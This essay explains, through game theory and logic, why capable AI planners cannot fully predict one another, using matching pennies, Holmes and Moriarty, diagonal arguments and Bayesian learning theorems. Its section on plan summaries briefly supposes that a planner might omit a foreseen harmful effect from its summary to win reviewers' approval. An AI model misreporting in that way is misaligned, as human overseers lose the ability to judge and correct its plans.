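# Can capable AI planners predict one another? Strategic unpredictability and the limits of plan summaries

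## The problem of forecasting agents who are forecasting you

Strategic unpredictability is the difficulty of forecasting an agent whose behaviour depends on its forecast of you. Economists and game theorists have studied it for about a century. It now matters for artificial intelligence because developers are building planners, AI systems that choose actions by forecasting their consequences. Any planner needs a good model of its surroundings, but one that acts among peers (other planners of about the same capability) must also predict what they will do while they are predicting what it will do.

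Many of the outcomes people care about in such a setting, such as a price level, a queue or a conflict, are systemic, meaning that several agents produce them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes game theory as the study of how rational players' interactions produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. Groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out, yet developers mostly build and test these systems in isolation.

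### Storms, traffic and epidemics

A storm does not react to its forecast, so better data and faster computers generally improve the forecast. Forecasts about people can change the outcome, because people act on them. When a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers turn onto it and the road fills. *Performative Prediction* (2023) classes such traffic predictions as self-negating and contrasts them with content recommendations, which can be self-fulfilling, as when a platform shows a viewer a video it predicts they will watch, and they watch it.

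In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered this argument for prices, and Herbert Simon answered it for elections. They showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast will be a fixed point, meaning that it stays correct after everyone has reacted to it.

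*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a stylised epidemic in which no single probability forecast is correct once policy makers have seen it. They impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents a wave of infections, and without distancing the wave always comes. A forecast of 80% therefore leads to distancing and few infections, while a forecast of 30% leads to no distancing and many infections. A conditional forecast, which states what will happen if others act in a certain way, avoids this problem. The forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" remains true whatever the policy makers do.

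In all these cases somebody publishes the forecast. But a peer with roughly the same information and ability as the forecaster can work out the forecast for itself and react without waiting for publication.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern illustrated the problem in a 1935 essay on perfect foresight with a chase from Arthur Conan Doyle, a passage reprinted in Glasner (2017), *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium*. Sherlock Holmes leaves London by train for Dover, pursued by Professor Moriarty. Holmes has seen Moriarty at the station and expects him to hire a faster special train. Each man can get off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, or ride on to Dover, and Holmes can expect to be killed if they both get off at the same station.

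Suppose Holmes plans to go to Dover. Moriarty foresees this and goes to Dover, so Holmes, foreseeing that, gets off at Canterbury. If Moriarty foresees Canterbury and stops there, Holmes does best to stay on the train to Dover, and the reasoning starts again. More intelligence on both sides would not end this cycle, because it could end only at a pair of choices that both men could foresee and still want to make, and no such pair exists. If the stations match, Holmes would rather have chosen the other one, and if they differ, Moriarty would.

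Morgenstern concluded that the chain of mutual forecasts could be broken "only through an arbitrary act", but added that the other party would have to foresee that act too. He thought the problem gets much worse with more than two people. He took the paradox to show that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium are incompatible.

Glasner, following a 1937 paper by Friedrich Hayek, thinks that Morgenstern mistook a definition for a cause. An equilibrium is by definition a state in which everyone's plans fit together, so people in it foresee one another correctly. This definition does not assume that anyone has special powers, and it does not explain how people would reach an equilibrium. On this reading, the railway story is a case with no equilibrium, at least if the chase happens once and each man must settle firmly on one station. The reply seems right, but it leaves open whether a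 state of mutually correct forecasts exists for real planners, and whether they would find it.

### Matching pennies

Game theory addresses the first of these questions with a few terms, which we can introduce using a simpler game than the railway chase. In matching pennies, two players, A and B, each turn a penny to Heads or Tails without seeing the other's choice. If the faces match, B pays A; if they differ, A pays B. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* begins with a version played for one dollar.

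| | B plays Heads | B plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Heads | A wins $1, B loses $1 | A loses $1, B wins $1 |
| A plays Tails | A loses $1, B wins $1 | A wins $1, B loses $1 |

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probabilities of its actions, after every possible history of play. In a single round there is no history, so a strategy is a choice of which face of the coin to show, or a probability of showing each face. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others.

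No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium here because, as on the railway, one player always wants to switch. To look for an equilibrium in mixed strategies, let *q* be the probability that B plays Heads. If A plays Heads, A wins a dollar with probability *q* and loses one with probability 1 − *q*, so A's expected gain is 2*q* − 1 dollars. If A plays Tails, it is 1 − 2*q* dollars.

If *q* were 0.6, Heads would earn A 20 cents a round on average and Tails would lose 20 cents, so A's best response would be Heads every time. B's best response would then be Tails every time, which contradicts the 0.6. The same contradiction follows for any *q* above one half and, with Heads and Tails swapped, for any *q* below it, so *q* must be exactly one half in equilibrium.

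Let *p* be the probability that A plays Heads. B's expected gain is 1 − 2*p* from Heads and 2*p* − 1 from Tails. Unless *p* is also one half, B strictly prefers one face and plays it every time, so *q* cannot be one half. The only remaining possibility is that both players mix 50/50. This is an equilibrium because each face then has an expected gain of zero for each player, so neither can do better by changing.

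Oddly, each player's probabilities in this method come from the other player's payoffs. In *Game Theory Basics I*, Nachbar (2023) flags this as a common source of mistakes. Against a 50/50 opponent, A would do equally well with any mix, so A's even mix matters only because it leaves B nothing to exploit.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many actions each has an equilibrium if players may randomise. John von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the equilibrium of the railway chase in their book on game theory, and Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces the numbers. They scored the chase from Moriarty's side: 100 for catching Holmes at either station, 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty rides on, and −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover. In the only equilibrium, Moriarty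 goes to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes does so with probability 0.4. Holmes then dies with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. He reaches the Continent with probability 16%, and in the remaining 36% of cases he avoids Moriarty at Canterbury but is still in England.

### Three things one might predict

The equilibrium settles only the odds of Holmes's death. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London. Carter objects that this confuses the odds before the journey with what happens on it, where Holmes either lives or dies. The word "forecast" tends to blur this distinction because it can refer to predicting either the odds or the outcome.

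A planner can try to forecast a peer's next action or the probabilities behind it. In matching pennies at equilibrium, no player, however capable, can predict the opponent's next coin with better than 50% accuracy. But as Foster and Young note, each player can be exactly right about the opponent's strategy, since both know it is 50/50. A planner that forecasts a 50% chance of Heads therefore has the strategy right but still can't tell which side the coin will show.

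It is not always obvious what those probabilities refer to. Sometimes the agent actually randomizes. Nachbar cites a report that a captain of the submarine USS *Lapon* rolled dice to time the sharp turns that reveal a pursuer, because a pursuer could learn any regular pattern. In other cases the probabilities are frequencies that an outside observer counts over many rounds. They may also express only a rival's uncertainty. If a planner follows a fixed rule but a peer cannot detect the pattern, the peer is still right to treat each choice as a coin toss.

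The combined outcome of many agents' behaviour can be easier or harder to forecast than the behaviour of any one agent. Imagine 1,000 drivers who each toss a fair coin to choose between two roads. Nobody can predict where a given driver will go, but the number on each road will usually fall within about 30 of 500. Foster and Young make a related point about repeated play, where the players' average behaviour may look regular to an observer even though the players never learn to predict each other. In other settings, the combined outcome is harder to forecast. Hammond and colleagues include systems that adapt to one another among their risk factors, because this adaptation can produce feedback loops and unpredictability that a test of one system alone would not reveal.

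Evidence about one of these forecasting targets does not carry over to the others. Logical arguments mostly concern the next action. Theorems on learning mostly concern the probabilities, and Foster and Young proved that players who do not know each other's payoffs can fail to learn even these probabilities. Simulations of many learners and recent experiments with groups of AI agents bear more directly on the systemic outcome.

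### Plan summaries and the missing effect

People who oversee a planner will seldom examine its whole plan, partly because of its size. They will instead read a plan summary, a short account of the plan and its expected effects, written for human reviewers. A complete strategy covers every possible history. Each round of matching pennies can end in four ways, so a strategy for only ten rounds has to cover 349,525 histories. A plan for running a supply chain would have to cover far more.

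Another reason is the reviewer's own limits. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that an agent inside the world it acts on is smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. This limits both the reviewer and the planner, whose own forecasts must already simplify. The paper also describes the problem of delegating to a much more intelligent agent, where whoever delegates has the formal power but the agent understands far more. A reviewer who could check every step of a capable planner's reasoning would have little need to delegate to it.

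A plan summary can leave out what happens when a rival plans the same way. Nachbar sets out a model, usually credited to the nineteenth-century economist Augustin Cournot, in which two firms each decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. A firm with the market to itself would earn most by producing 45 units and selling them at 55. If each firm's planner assumes the rival is idle, both summaries will read "produce 45, expect a price of 55." Total output will then be 90, the price will drop to 10, and neither firm will make a profit. Each plan is sound on its own assumptions, but the price collapse appears in neither summary.

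When a reviewer discovers the collapse afterwards, one possible explanation is that the planner forecast it but left it out of the summary to save space or win approval. Another is that the planner failed to foresee it. That would be a real failing in this market, because a planner that knew the costs and demand could have computed the game's single equilibrium, in which each firm produces 30 units and the price is 40. But there are also effects that no planner could have foreseen. A summary of Holmes's plan could have included the 48% chance of death, but not the platform where Moriarty would be standing, because at equilibrium nobody could have predicted that, however capable they were.

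When a systemic effect is missing from a plan summary, the planner may have left it out, failed to see it, or been unable to foresee it. The summary looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. More candid reporting would help with an omission, and a better planner would help with an oversight. Neither would help when the effect depends on agents who are themselves forecasting the planner, as Moriarty was when Holmes had to decide where to get off the train.

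## Logical arguments that two agents cannot fully predict each other

Holmes and Moriarty could not both foresee where the other would get off the train. Logicians and philosophers have proved several similar limits on prediction for agents in general. The proofs rest on different assumptions about the agents' motives, knowledge and computing power, so some results are more relevant than others to real planners.

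### The diagonal argument

The shortest proof is the diagonal argument, which takes its name from Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain all the real numbers. It shows that a predictor must fail on an agent that consults the prediction and does the opposite. For example, if a predictor always gives a definite forecast of which face of a penny an agent will show, the agent can learn the forecast and show the other face.

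1. The predictor has to forecast either Heads or Tails.
2. If it forecasts Heads, the agent shows Tails and the forecast is wrong.
3. If it forecasts Tails, the agent shows Heads and the forecast is wrong again.
4. The predictor has no other forecast to give, so it cannot be right about this agent.

Better data or a better method would not help the predictor, because these steps apply however it reaches its forecast. But they assume that the predictor always reaches a forecast, that the agent can learn the forecast in time, and that the agent wants to prove it wrong.

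An agent that can run its predictor can learn the forecast without being told. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg used this fact to build, for any given predictor, a sequence of 0s and 1s that the predictor gets wrong at every step. The predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. Legg's construction runs the program on an empty sequence and takes the opposite of its guess as the first symbol. It then runs the program on that symbol, adds the opposite of the new guess, and so on.

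A predictor might guess 0 at the start and afterwards guess that the last symbol will repeat. If each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess, the first symbol is 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the second symbol is 0, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The predictor gets every symbol wrong, even though the alternating pattern is easy to continue.

Legg measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that computes it. In his sense, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program for it needs only the predictor's code and a short instruction to flip each guess. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be at least about that complex itself. If it were much simpler,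 the sequence that defeats it would be simple enough that the predictor should be able to learn it. Such predictors exist, and they need to be only slightly more complex than the sequences they can learn.

The theorem covers deterministic predictors that a computer could run, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Legg notes that predictors that guess at random with chosen probabilities are also limited. The sequence's builder can estimate those probabilities and each time write down the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

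For planners, this means that no single forecasting method can learn to predict every possible peer about as complex as the planner using it. This is a worst-case result, and most peers may be much easier to predict. Legg also proved that one short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence that some program generates fast enough, taking fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the *n*th symbol. An agent this fast cannot defeat the predictor because it does not have time to run the predictor itself. But after only 20 symbols, the predictor has to run about two million programs for up to two million steps each, or up to 4.4 trillion steps in all, to guess the next one. A planner with vastly more computing power than its target might be able to run something similar, but a planner facing a peer could not.

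### Two programs that simulate each other

In the diagonal argument, only the agent examines the predictor. A predictor facing another planner would also want to examine that planner, most obviously by simulating it.

Suppose program A decides what to do by running program B and copying its choice, while B decides by running A and doing the opposite. When A runs B, that run starts a run of A, which starts another run of B, and so on, so neither program ever reaches a decision or halts.

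This regress does not require conflict. If B also copied A, both playing Heads or both playing Tails would be consistent with their programs, but the programs would still never halt. Two planners that wanted only to coordinate could get stuck in the same way.

Two programs cannot each decide by fully simulating the other, however well they are written, if simulating a program takes at least as many steps as running it. Suppose A takes *a* steps to decide and B takes *b* steps. A has to run the whole of B and then act on the result, so *a* is greater than *b*. For the same reason *b* is greater than *a*, which is impossible. At least one of the programs must therefore stop its simulation early and rely on something else, such as a guess or a cruder model of the other.

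The regress depends on step-by-step simulation, which is only one way of predicting a program. A programmer who sees that a program ignores its input and always prints "Heads" can predict its output without running it. Programs can sometimes avoid the regress by proving facts about each other's code. So can agents with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that randomises its answer where a definite one would be contradictory.

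### Whether predictor and avoider can both finish

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven used the diagonal argument to claim that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, whatever psychologists learn. Takács traces the argument back to two papers on physics that Karl Popper published in 1950.

In one of Scriven's examples, a driver with a terrible record applies for collision insurance, and the insurance agent rejects the application. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully, and so may prove the agent wrong. The agent never announced a forecast, but the refusal revealed it. Scriven's main argument also covers forecasts that the predictor keeps entirely secret.

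The argument concerns an agent, the avoider, that wants to avoid being predicted. It chooses rationally among two or more options and cares more about surprising the predictor than about any difference between the options. It also knows what information the predictor has and can work out what that information implies before choosing. If the information implied a correct forecast, the avoider would work out that forecast, even if the predictor kept it secret, and choose something else, making the forecast false. The information must therefore imply either a false forecast or none at all.

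An avoider with *n* options can be sure of defeating only *n* − 1 predictors, because *n* predictors could name every option between them. But an avoider can often add options. In Scriven's Cold War example, the United States has a 75% chance of stopping an attack if it concentrates its missile defences on the right city. If the Soviet Union has two cities to choose from, the chance of a successful defence halves to 37.5%. If it has five, the chance falls to 15%. A planner that can act in many ways should be harder to predict for the same reason.

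Lewis and Richardson replied in 1966 in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They agreed that reversing the forecast would not help the predictor, since the avoider would duplicate the reversed forecast and violate it. But they objected that Scriven had assumed, apparently without noticing, that the predictor and the avoider could both finish their calculations.

The argument works only if both the predictor and the avoider finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that this predictor was too weak. If the avoider runs out of time, it never learns the forecast and cannot deliberately contradict it. But each has to reproduce the other's reasoning, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson called the assumption that both could have enough time to finish the Compatibility Premise, and they saw no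 reason to accept it.

Without that premise, only two weaker claims hold. For any given avoider, a predictor could in principle calculate enough to succeed, and for any given predictor, an avoider could in principle calculate enough to escape. Neither claim gives Scriven an avoider that no predictor could predict. Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider with no limit on its calculation, which waits until it has worked out the forecast. But the predictor could be unlimited too, and then, unless the premise were true after all, both would calculate for ever, as in the simulation regress.

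The reply seems right as an answer to Scriven, but it gives a planner little reason to expect that it can predict a peer. If each side can finish its calculation only by doing more steps than the other, then neither of two equally capable planners can finish.

| Predictor's steps | Avoider's steps | Who finishes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | Predictor | The forecast is correct |
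| 900 | 1,000 | Avoider | The predictor has to guess, and the avoider can evade the guess |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither | Both have to guess |

If the predictor and the avoider have equal resources, neither finishes its calculation. The predictor can then only guess, and if the avoider's fallback choice has no pattern that the predictor knows, a guess between two options will be right half the time. So the predictor still fails under Lewis and Richardson's reply, but because it never completes a forecast rather than because the avoider defeats it, as in Scriven's argument.

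Real peers are only roughly equal, so one will usually have a small edge. In this simple model, even a few extra steps decide the contest, and a planner that does not know who has the edge cannot know whether to trust its forecast. The model also leaves out shortcuts. A predictor might notice a habit of the avoider's that makes a full simulation unnecessary, but an avoider of equal ability could notice the same habit and break it.

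### A limit that more computing power cannot remove

The physicist David Wolpert proved a result that holds no matter how much time the agents have. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) defines an inference device, a term that covers anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls part of the world. An inference device has a setup, such as the question someone asks it, and a conclusion, which is either yes or no. The device infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity could take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?"

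Two devices are distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's conclusions.

In his illustration, Bob must say whether Alice will answer yes, and at the same time Alice must say whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right if their answers match and Alice is right if they differ, so exactly one of them is right whatever they answer. The payoffs have the same structure as matching pennies, with correct answers in place of dollars.

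This can happen even if neither Bob nor Alice is hostile, because the conflict comes from the pair of questions. Their thinking speed and the laws of physics don't matter either. Lewis and Richardson's objection about unfinished calculations does not apply here, because the definition requires every device to give an answer.

Two devices may be able to infer each other if they are not distinguishable, meaning that setting up one restricts how someone can set up the other. One device can also infer another without the reverse being true. In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest. Wolpert had earlier proved, in *Physical limits of inference* (2007), that no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, a more powerful kind that is this theory's counterpart to a computer that can run any program.

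The theorem rules out a guarantee that Bob and Alice will always predict each other correctly. They could still do so on almost every question that anyone would want to ask. On the pair of questions where one of them must fail, their success rates always add up to 100%. Bob could be right 90% of the time if Alice were right only 10% of the time, but two equally good predictors would each be right half the time.

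### Beliefs about beliefs

Planners that model one another will also form beliefs about each other's beliefs. Game theorists study these beliefs because whether a player acts rationally depends on what she thinks the others will do, and therefore on what she thinks they believe. *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, by Brandenburger and Keisler, presents a paradox in these chains of belief. It uses "assumption" to mean a player's strongest belief, one that implies everything else the player believes about the matter. The paradox is the sentence "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

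If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then she thinks that what he assumes about her is right, so she does not believe that his assumption is wrong. If she does not believe that it is wrong, then she thinks that what he assumes about her is wrong, so she does believe that his assumption is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so nobody can have this combination of beliefs.

The formal theorem concerns belief models, which list each player's possible states of mind and specify, for each of Ann's states, which of Bob's states she considers possible, and vice versa. A model is complete for a language if, for every statement in the language that is true of one player in at least one state, the other player has a state in which they assume exactly that statement. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no belief model is complete for a language containing its own first-order logic,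 meaning the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some" applied to the players' states and beliefs. Every model therefore has a hole, a statement that could be true of one player but that the other can never assume.

They also found ways around the theorem. For example, complete models exist if the language lacks negation, so that players cannot express thoughts like "Bob's assumption is wrong". Their positive results suggest that the problem depends on players' assumptions and does not arise for belief alone.

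The theorem has fewer implications for forecasts than the other results do. It implies that a planner cannot count on having a hypothesis for everything it could express about a peer's state of mind. Ann may still predict Bob's next action correctly despite a hole in her model, since the thoughts she cannot assume may never affect his actions.

### What the arguments need

These results are easy to overstate, as a discussion on the web forum LessWrong illustrates. *Diagonalization* (Habryka, 2025) describes an agent so much more competent than its opponent that it can easily predict everything the opponent will do, including how the opponent will react to the agent's moves. The agent can then treat the opponent like any other part of its environment. Habryka argues that two agents cannot do this to each other. In rock-paper-scissors, if A foresees that B will play rock, A will play paper.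 But if B foresees the paper, B will play scissors, which contradicts A's forecast.

Habryka had first claimed, more broadly, that two agents cannot predict each other. A commenter objected that this holds only if one of them acts contrary to the other's forecast. The commenter compared it to the halting problem: no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but people can often prove that a particular program will. The commenter also denied that one of two agents must always be "bigger" and contain the other. A Python program can print a Java program that prints the original Python program, and neither is bigger.

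Habryka accepted these points and limited the proof to adversarial games. The revised version also makes an exception for games with a Nash equilibrium, where two agents that predicted each other would have to play it. Rock-paper-scissors in fact has such an equilibrium, in which each player chooses each move with probability one third. As in matching pennies, the contradiction therefore applies to predicting the players' actual moves, not their probabilities.

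The objection about motives matters a great deal in practice because agents sometimes want to be predicted. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road each want the other to foresee which way they will swerve. A commenter on Habryka's post gives an example based on Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it predicts that the player will take only that box. If the predictor is simpler than the player, the player has to keep its reasoning simple enough to predict, or it will lose the prize.

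An agent that has some desire to be unpredictable may still have stronger reasons to do the obvious thing. Suppose a delivery company's planner saves $100 by taking the shorter of two routes and gains $10 by surprising a rival. The rival can confidently forecast the shorter route, even if it announces the forecast. Scriven's argument does not apply here, because it requires surprise to be worth more than the difference in value between the options.

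The peer must also be able to learn or compute the forecast. If the predictor has information that its peer does not know about, the peer may reconstruct the wrong forecast and evade that one instead. Scriven concedes this but adds that the advantage tends not to last. When the predictor acts on its forecasts, the peer can see that it is losing and either improve its reconstruction or start choosing at random. A predictor with secret information therefore does best to save it for when a lot is at stake.

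Finally, a predictor might forecast probabilities instead of a definite choice. Scriven thought an avoider could defeat these forecasts just as easily. For example, if the predictor concludes that the avoider will pick from one half of its options 70% of the time, the avoider can pick from that half 30% of the time. But under this rule, a forecast of 50% is correct, because the avoider then picks from that half 50% of the time.

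A more determined avoider that knows the forecast can defeat even this by showing Heads whenever the forecast chance of Heads is 50% or less, and Tails otherwise. No probability is then correct. The predictor can still limit its error by forecasting 50% every time, though that forecast is uninformative. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the forecast probability of Heads and the outcome, counting Heads as 1 and Tails as 0, so lower scores are better. Against this avoider, a predictor that is certain of either face scores 1, the worst possible result, while a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the avoider does.

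The diagonal argument therefore rules out certainty about a peer that wants to defeat the forecast and can, but it still allows good probabilistic forecasts of the many peers that lack the motive or the means.

### Public forecasts that stay correct

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Simon describe forecasts, called fixed points, that stay correct even after people react to their publication. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises the method. The actual price is *p* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the published forecast and *R* describes how people react to it. A fixed point is a forecast for which *R*(*P*) = *P*, and one exists if *R* is continuous and its values stay within fixed bounds.

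Consider a crop whose price falls when farmers plant more of it, and suppose they plant more when they expect a high price. If they believe the published forecast, let the reaction function be

*R*(*P*) = 120 − 0.5*P*.

Without a forecast, the farmers expect last year's price of 100, so the actual price will be 120 − 0.5 × 100 = 70. An economist who works this out privately will be right, but if she publishes 70, farmers will plant less and the price will be 85. To publish a forecast that is still correct after farmers respond to it, she has to solve *P* = 120 − 0.5*P*, which gives 80.

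A correct forecast must exist because the actual price varies continuously with the forecast. At a forecast of 0, the actual price of 120 is above the forecast, and at a forecast of 120, the actual price of 60 is below it, so the two must be equal somewhere in between.

If the reaction to a forecast jumps, there may be no fixed point. Scriven used an election to make this objection to Simon. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote, but 4% of the electorate would switch to the opponent if a forecast showed the candidate winning. Any forecast above 50% then produces a result of 48%, and any forecast of 50% or less produces 52%, so no forecast is correct. If only 1% of the electorate would switch, a forecast of 51% would be correct. Jumps like this are plausible in elections because the predicted winner changes at 50%.

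*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proposes randomising the forecast to cope with jumps. In its example, an event is one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. But suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between publishing 50% and 50.2%. The event then happens 51% of the time after the lower forecast and 49.2% after the higher one. On average it happens 50.1% of the time, which equals the average forecast.

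The paper proves that a forecaster can always find randomised forecasts that pass this kind of test, whatever the reaction, as long as outcomes stay within a bounded range. However, such forecasts may be useless. In the example, they are always close to 50%, so they reveal almost nothing, and their average squared error is about 0.25. Publishing a forecast of 0% instead would have lowered the event's frequency to 1% and the error to 0.01.

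Even when a fixed point exists, it is not easy to find. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster needs to know the whole reaction function, including how much people believe the forecast. Suppose the farmers give equal weight to the forecast and to last year's price of 100. The correct public forecast is then 76, and an economist who publishes 80 because she expects everyone to believe her will see a price of 75. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a more general model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

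A large group's total behavior can still be predictable when some members are contrarian. Palacio-Vera models groups made up of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect most others to do. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors joining a bank run are trackers. If a significant share of the group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast can exist even where a correct private one does not. No single person in these models can affect the total, so nobody can falsify the forecast alone.

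That last condition may fail among AI planners. Scriven observed that Simon's pollster succeeds only by knowing two things the voters do not: how they would have voted without the forecast, and how they will react to it. A single rich voter who wanted to spoil the forecast could pay for a poll and learn both. In the crop market, a peer with a large stock of grain could likewise calculate that the published price of 80 would otherwise be correct, then sell enough to push the price below it.

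## Theorems on whether rational players can learn to predict each other

The logical arguments concern what agents can work out about each other by reasoning alone. Planners that share a market or a road network meet repeatedly, so they can also watch what the others do. Game theorists have asked whether watching is enough for rational players to learn to predict each other. In their models, players repeat the same game indefinitely and revise their beliefs about one another after every round, and predicting an opponent means getting the probabilities of its next actions right.

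### A grain of truth

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved the most hopeful result. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, plays a best response to those beliefs, and updates them by Bayes's rule, which multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened. The theorem assumes that the players' initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. (The exact condition is slightly weaker.) Under this assumption, the players learn to predict the future course of the game.

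Suppose A is 98% confident that B tosses a fair coin every round, and gives a 1% chance each to "always Heads" and "always Tails". In fact B always plays Heads. The first Heads eliminates "always Tails", and every Heads halves the weight of the fair coin relative to "always Heads". After seven rounds, A thinks "always Heads" is more likely than not, and after ten rounds A is 91% sure of it. If A had initially given "always Heads" a one-in-a-million chance, A would have needed about 20 rounds to reach even odds.

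Because the players best respond to beliefs that become accurate, their play eventually resembles a Nash equilibrium. They may stay wrong about situations that never arise, such as how B would react to a move that A never makes.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer that meets the condition. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose two players repeat this game, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect for ever. The best response is to cooperate until just before the other seems likely to stop, and then defect for ever. This is the kind of strategy the other player expects,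 so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth.

### Two players who each expect a biased coin

Matching pennies is a harder case. Foster and Young study two short-sighted players who each believe that the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and who consider every bias possible. These beliefs seem open-minded and sensible, because each player would toss a coin with a fixed bias in equilibrium.

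In the version played for a dollar, A wants the faces to match and B wants them to differ. If a player starts out thinking every bias equally likely, its estimate of the opponent's chance of Heads after *n* rounds with *k* Heads is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose that after nine rounds B has shown Heads six times and A has shown it four times. A puts B's chance of Heads at 7/11, or 64%, so A's best response is Heads. B puts A's chance of Heads at 5/11, or 45%, so B's best response is also Heads. Both players therefore play Heads with certainty, while each forecasts that the other will choose randomly. A's forecast is wrong by 36 percentage points and B's by 55.

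More data does not help. If we follow these two players from the first round, and have them treat an estimate of exactly 50% as a slight lean towards Heads, the game goes like this:

| Rounds | A shows | B shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails | B |
| 2–3 | Tails | Tails | A |
| 4–6 | Tails | Heads | B |
| 7–10 | Heads | Heads | A |
| 11–15 | Heads | Tails | B |

The pattern continues forever, with each run one round longer than the last. Both estimates approach 50%, even though neither player ever randomizes. Each player's beliefs allow for a coin of any bias but give no probability to the opponent's real strategy, which reacts to the history of play.

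Game theorists call this way of learning fictitious play. In its usual form, a player forecasts the opponent's next action from the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, then plays a best response to that forecast.

### Nachbar's objection

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1996) showed why letting the players consider more kinds of strategy tends not to solve this problem.

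By the diagonal argument, every forecasting rule, even a probabilistic one, fails badly against some strategy, so no player can learn to predict them all. A's beliefs must therefore leave some strategies out, and a theory of learning has to explain why B's actual strategy is not one of them.

Nachbar gives each player a set of "conventional" strategies, such as all those within some limit on complexity. A player uses a conventional strategy if one is a best response, and is otherwise free to use any strategy. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply if the players could learn to predict any conventional strategies and each had a conventional best response. To avoid building the answer into the assumptions, Nachbar also requires the sets to be neutral. Among other things, they cannot depend on the payoffs, and a set that contains a strategy must also contain trivial variants of it, such as the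 same strategy with Heads and Tails swapped.

The theorem is that in many games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, no beliefs satisfy both requirements for both players. The argument for matching pennies is short:

1. Suppose some deterministic strategy *s* is conventional for A and is also a best response to A's beliefs.
2. B could run *s* and always show the opposite face, which would cost A a dollar every round. This strategy is a trivial variant of *s*, so by neutrality it is conventional for B.
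3. A could have broken even on average by tossing a fair coin. If A still prefers *s*, A must be convinced that B will not play the opposite of *s*, so convinced that A could not learn to predict it if B did.
4. So there is a conventional strategy that A cannot learn to predict, which breaks the first requirement.

Randomising does not rescue A. If a random strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy that it might end up following.

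Nachbar's simplest example has the same three conventional strategies as before: a fair coin, "always Heads" and "always Tails". If each player gives all three some probability, one best response for A is to see what B shows in the first round and match it for ever, and one for B is to see what A shows and do the opposite for ever. Neither best response is one of the three conventional strategies. Suppose both players open with Heads. From the second round on, A shows Heads and B shows Tails, so A loses every time. B has now shown both faces, which rules out the two constant strategies, so A concludes that B is tossing a fair coin and goes on believing it however many more Tails B shows.

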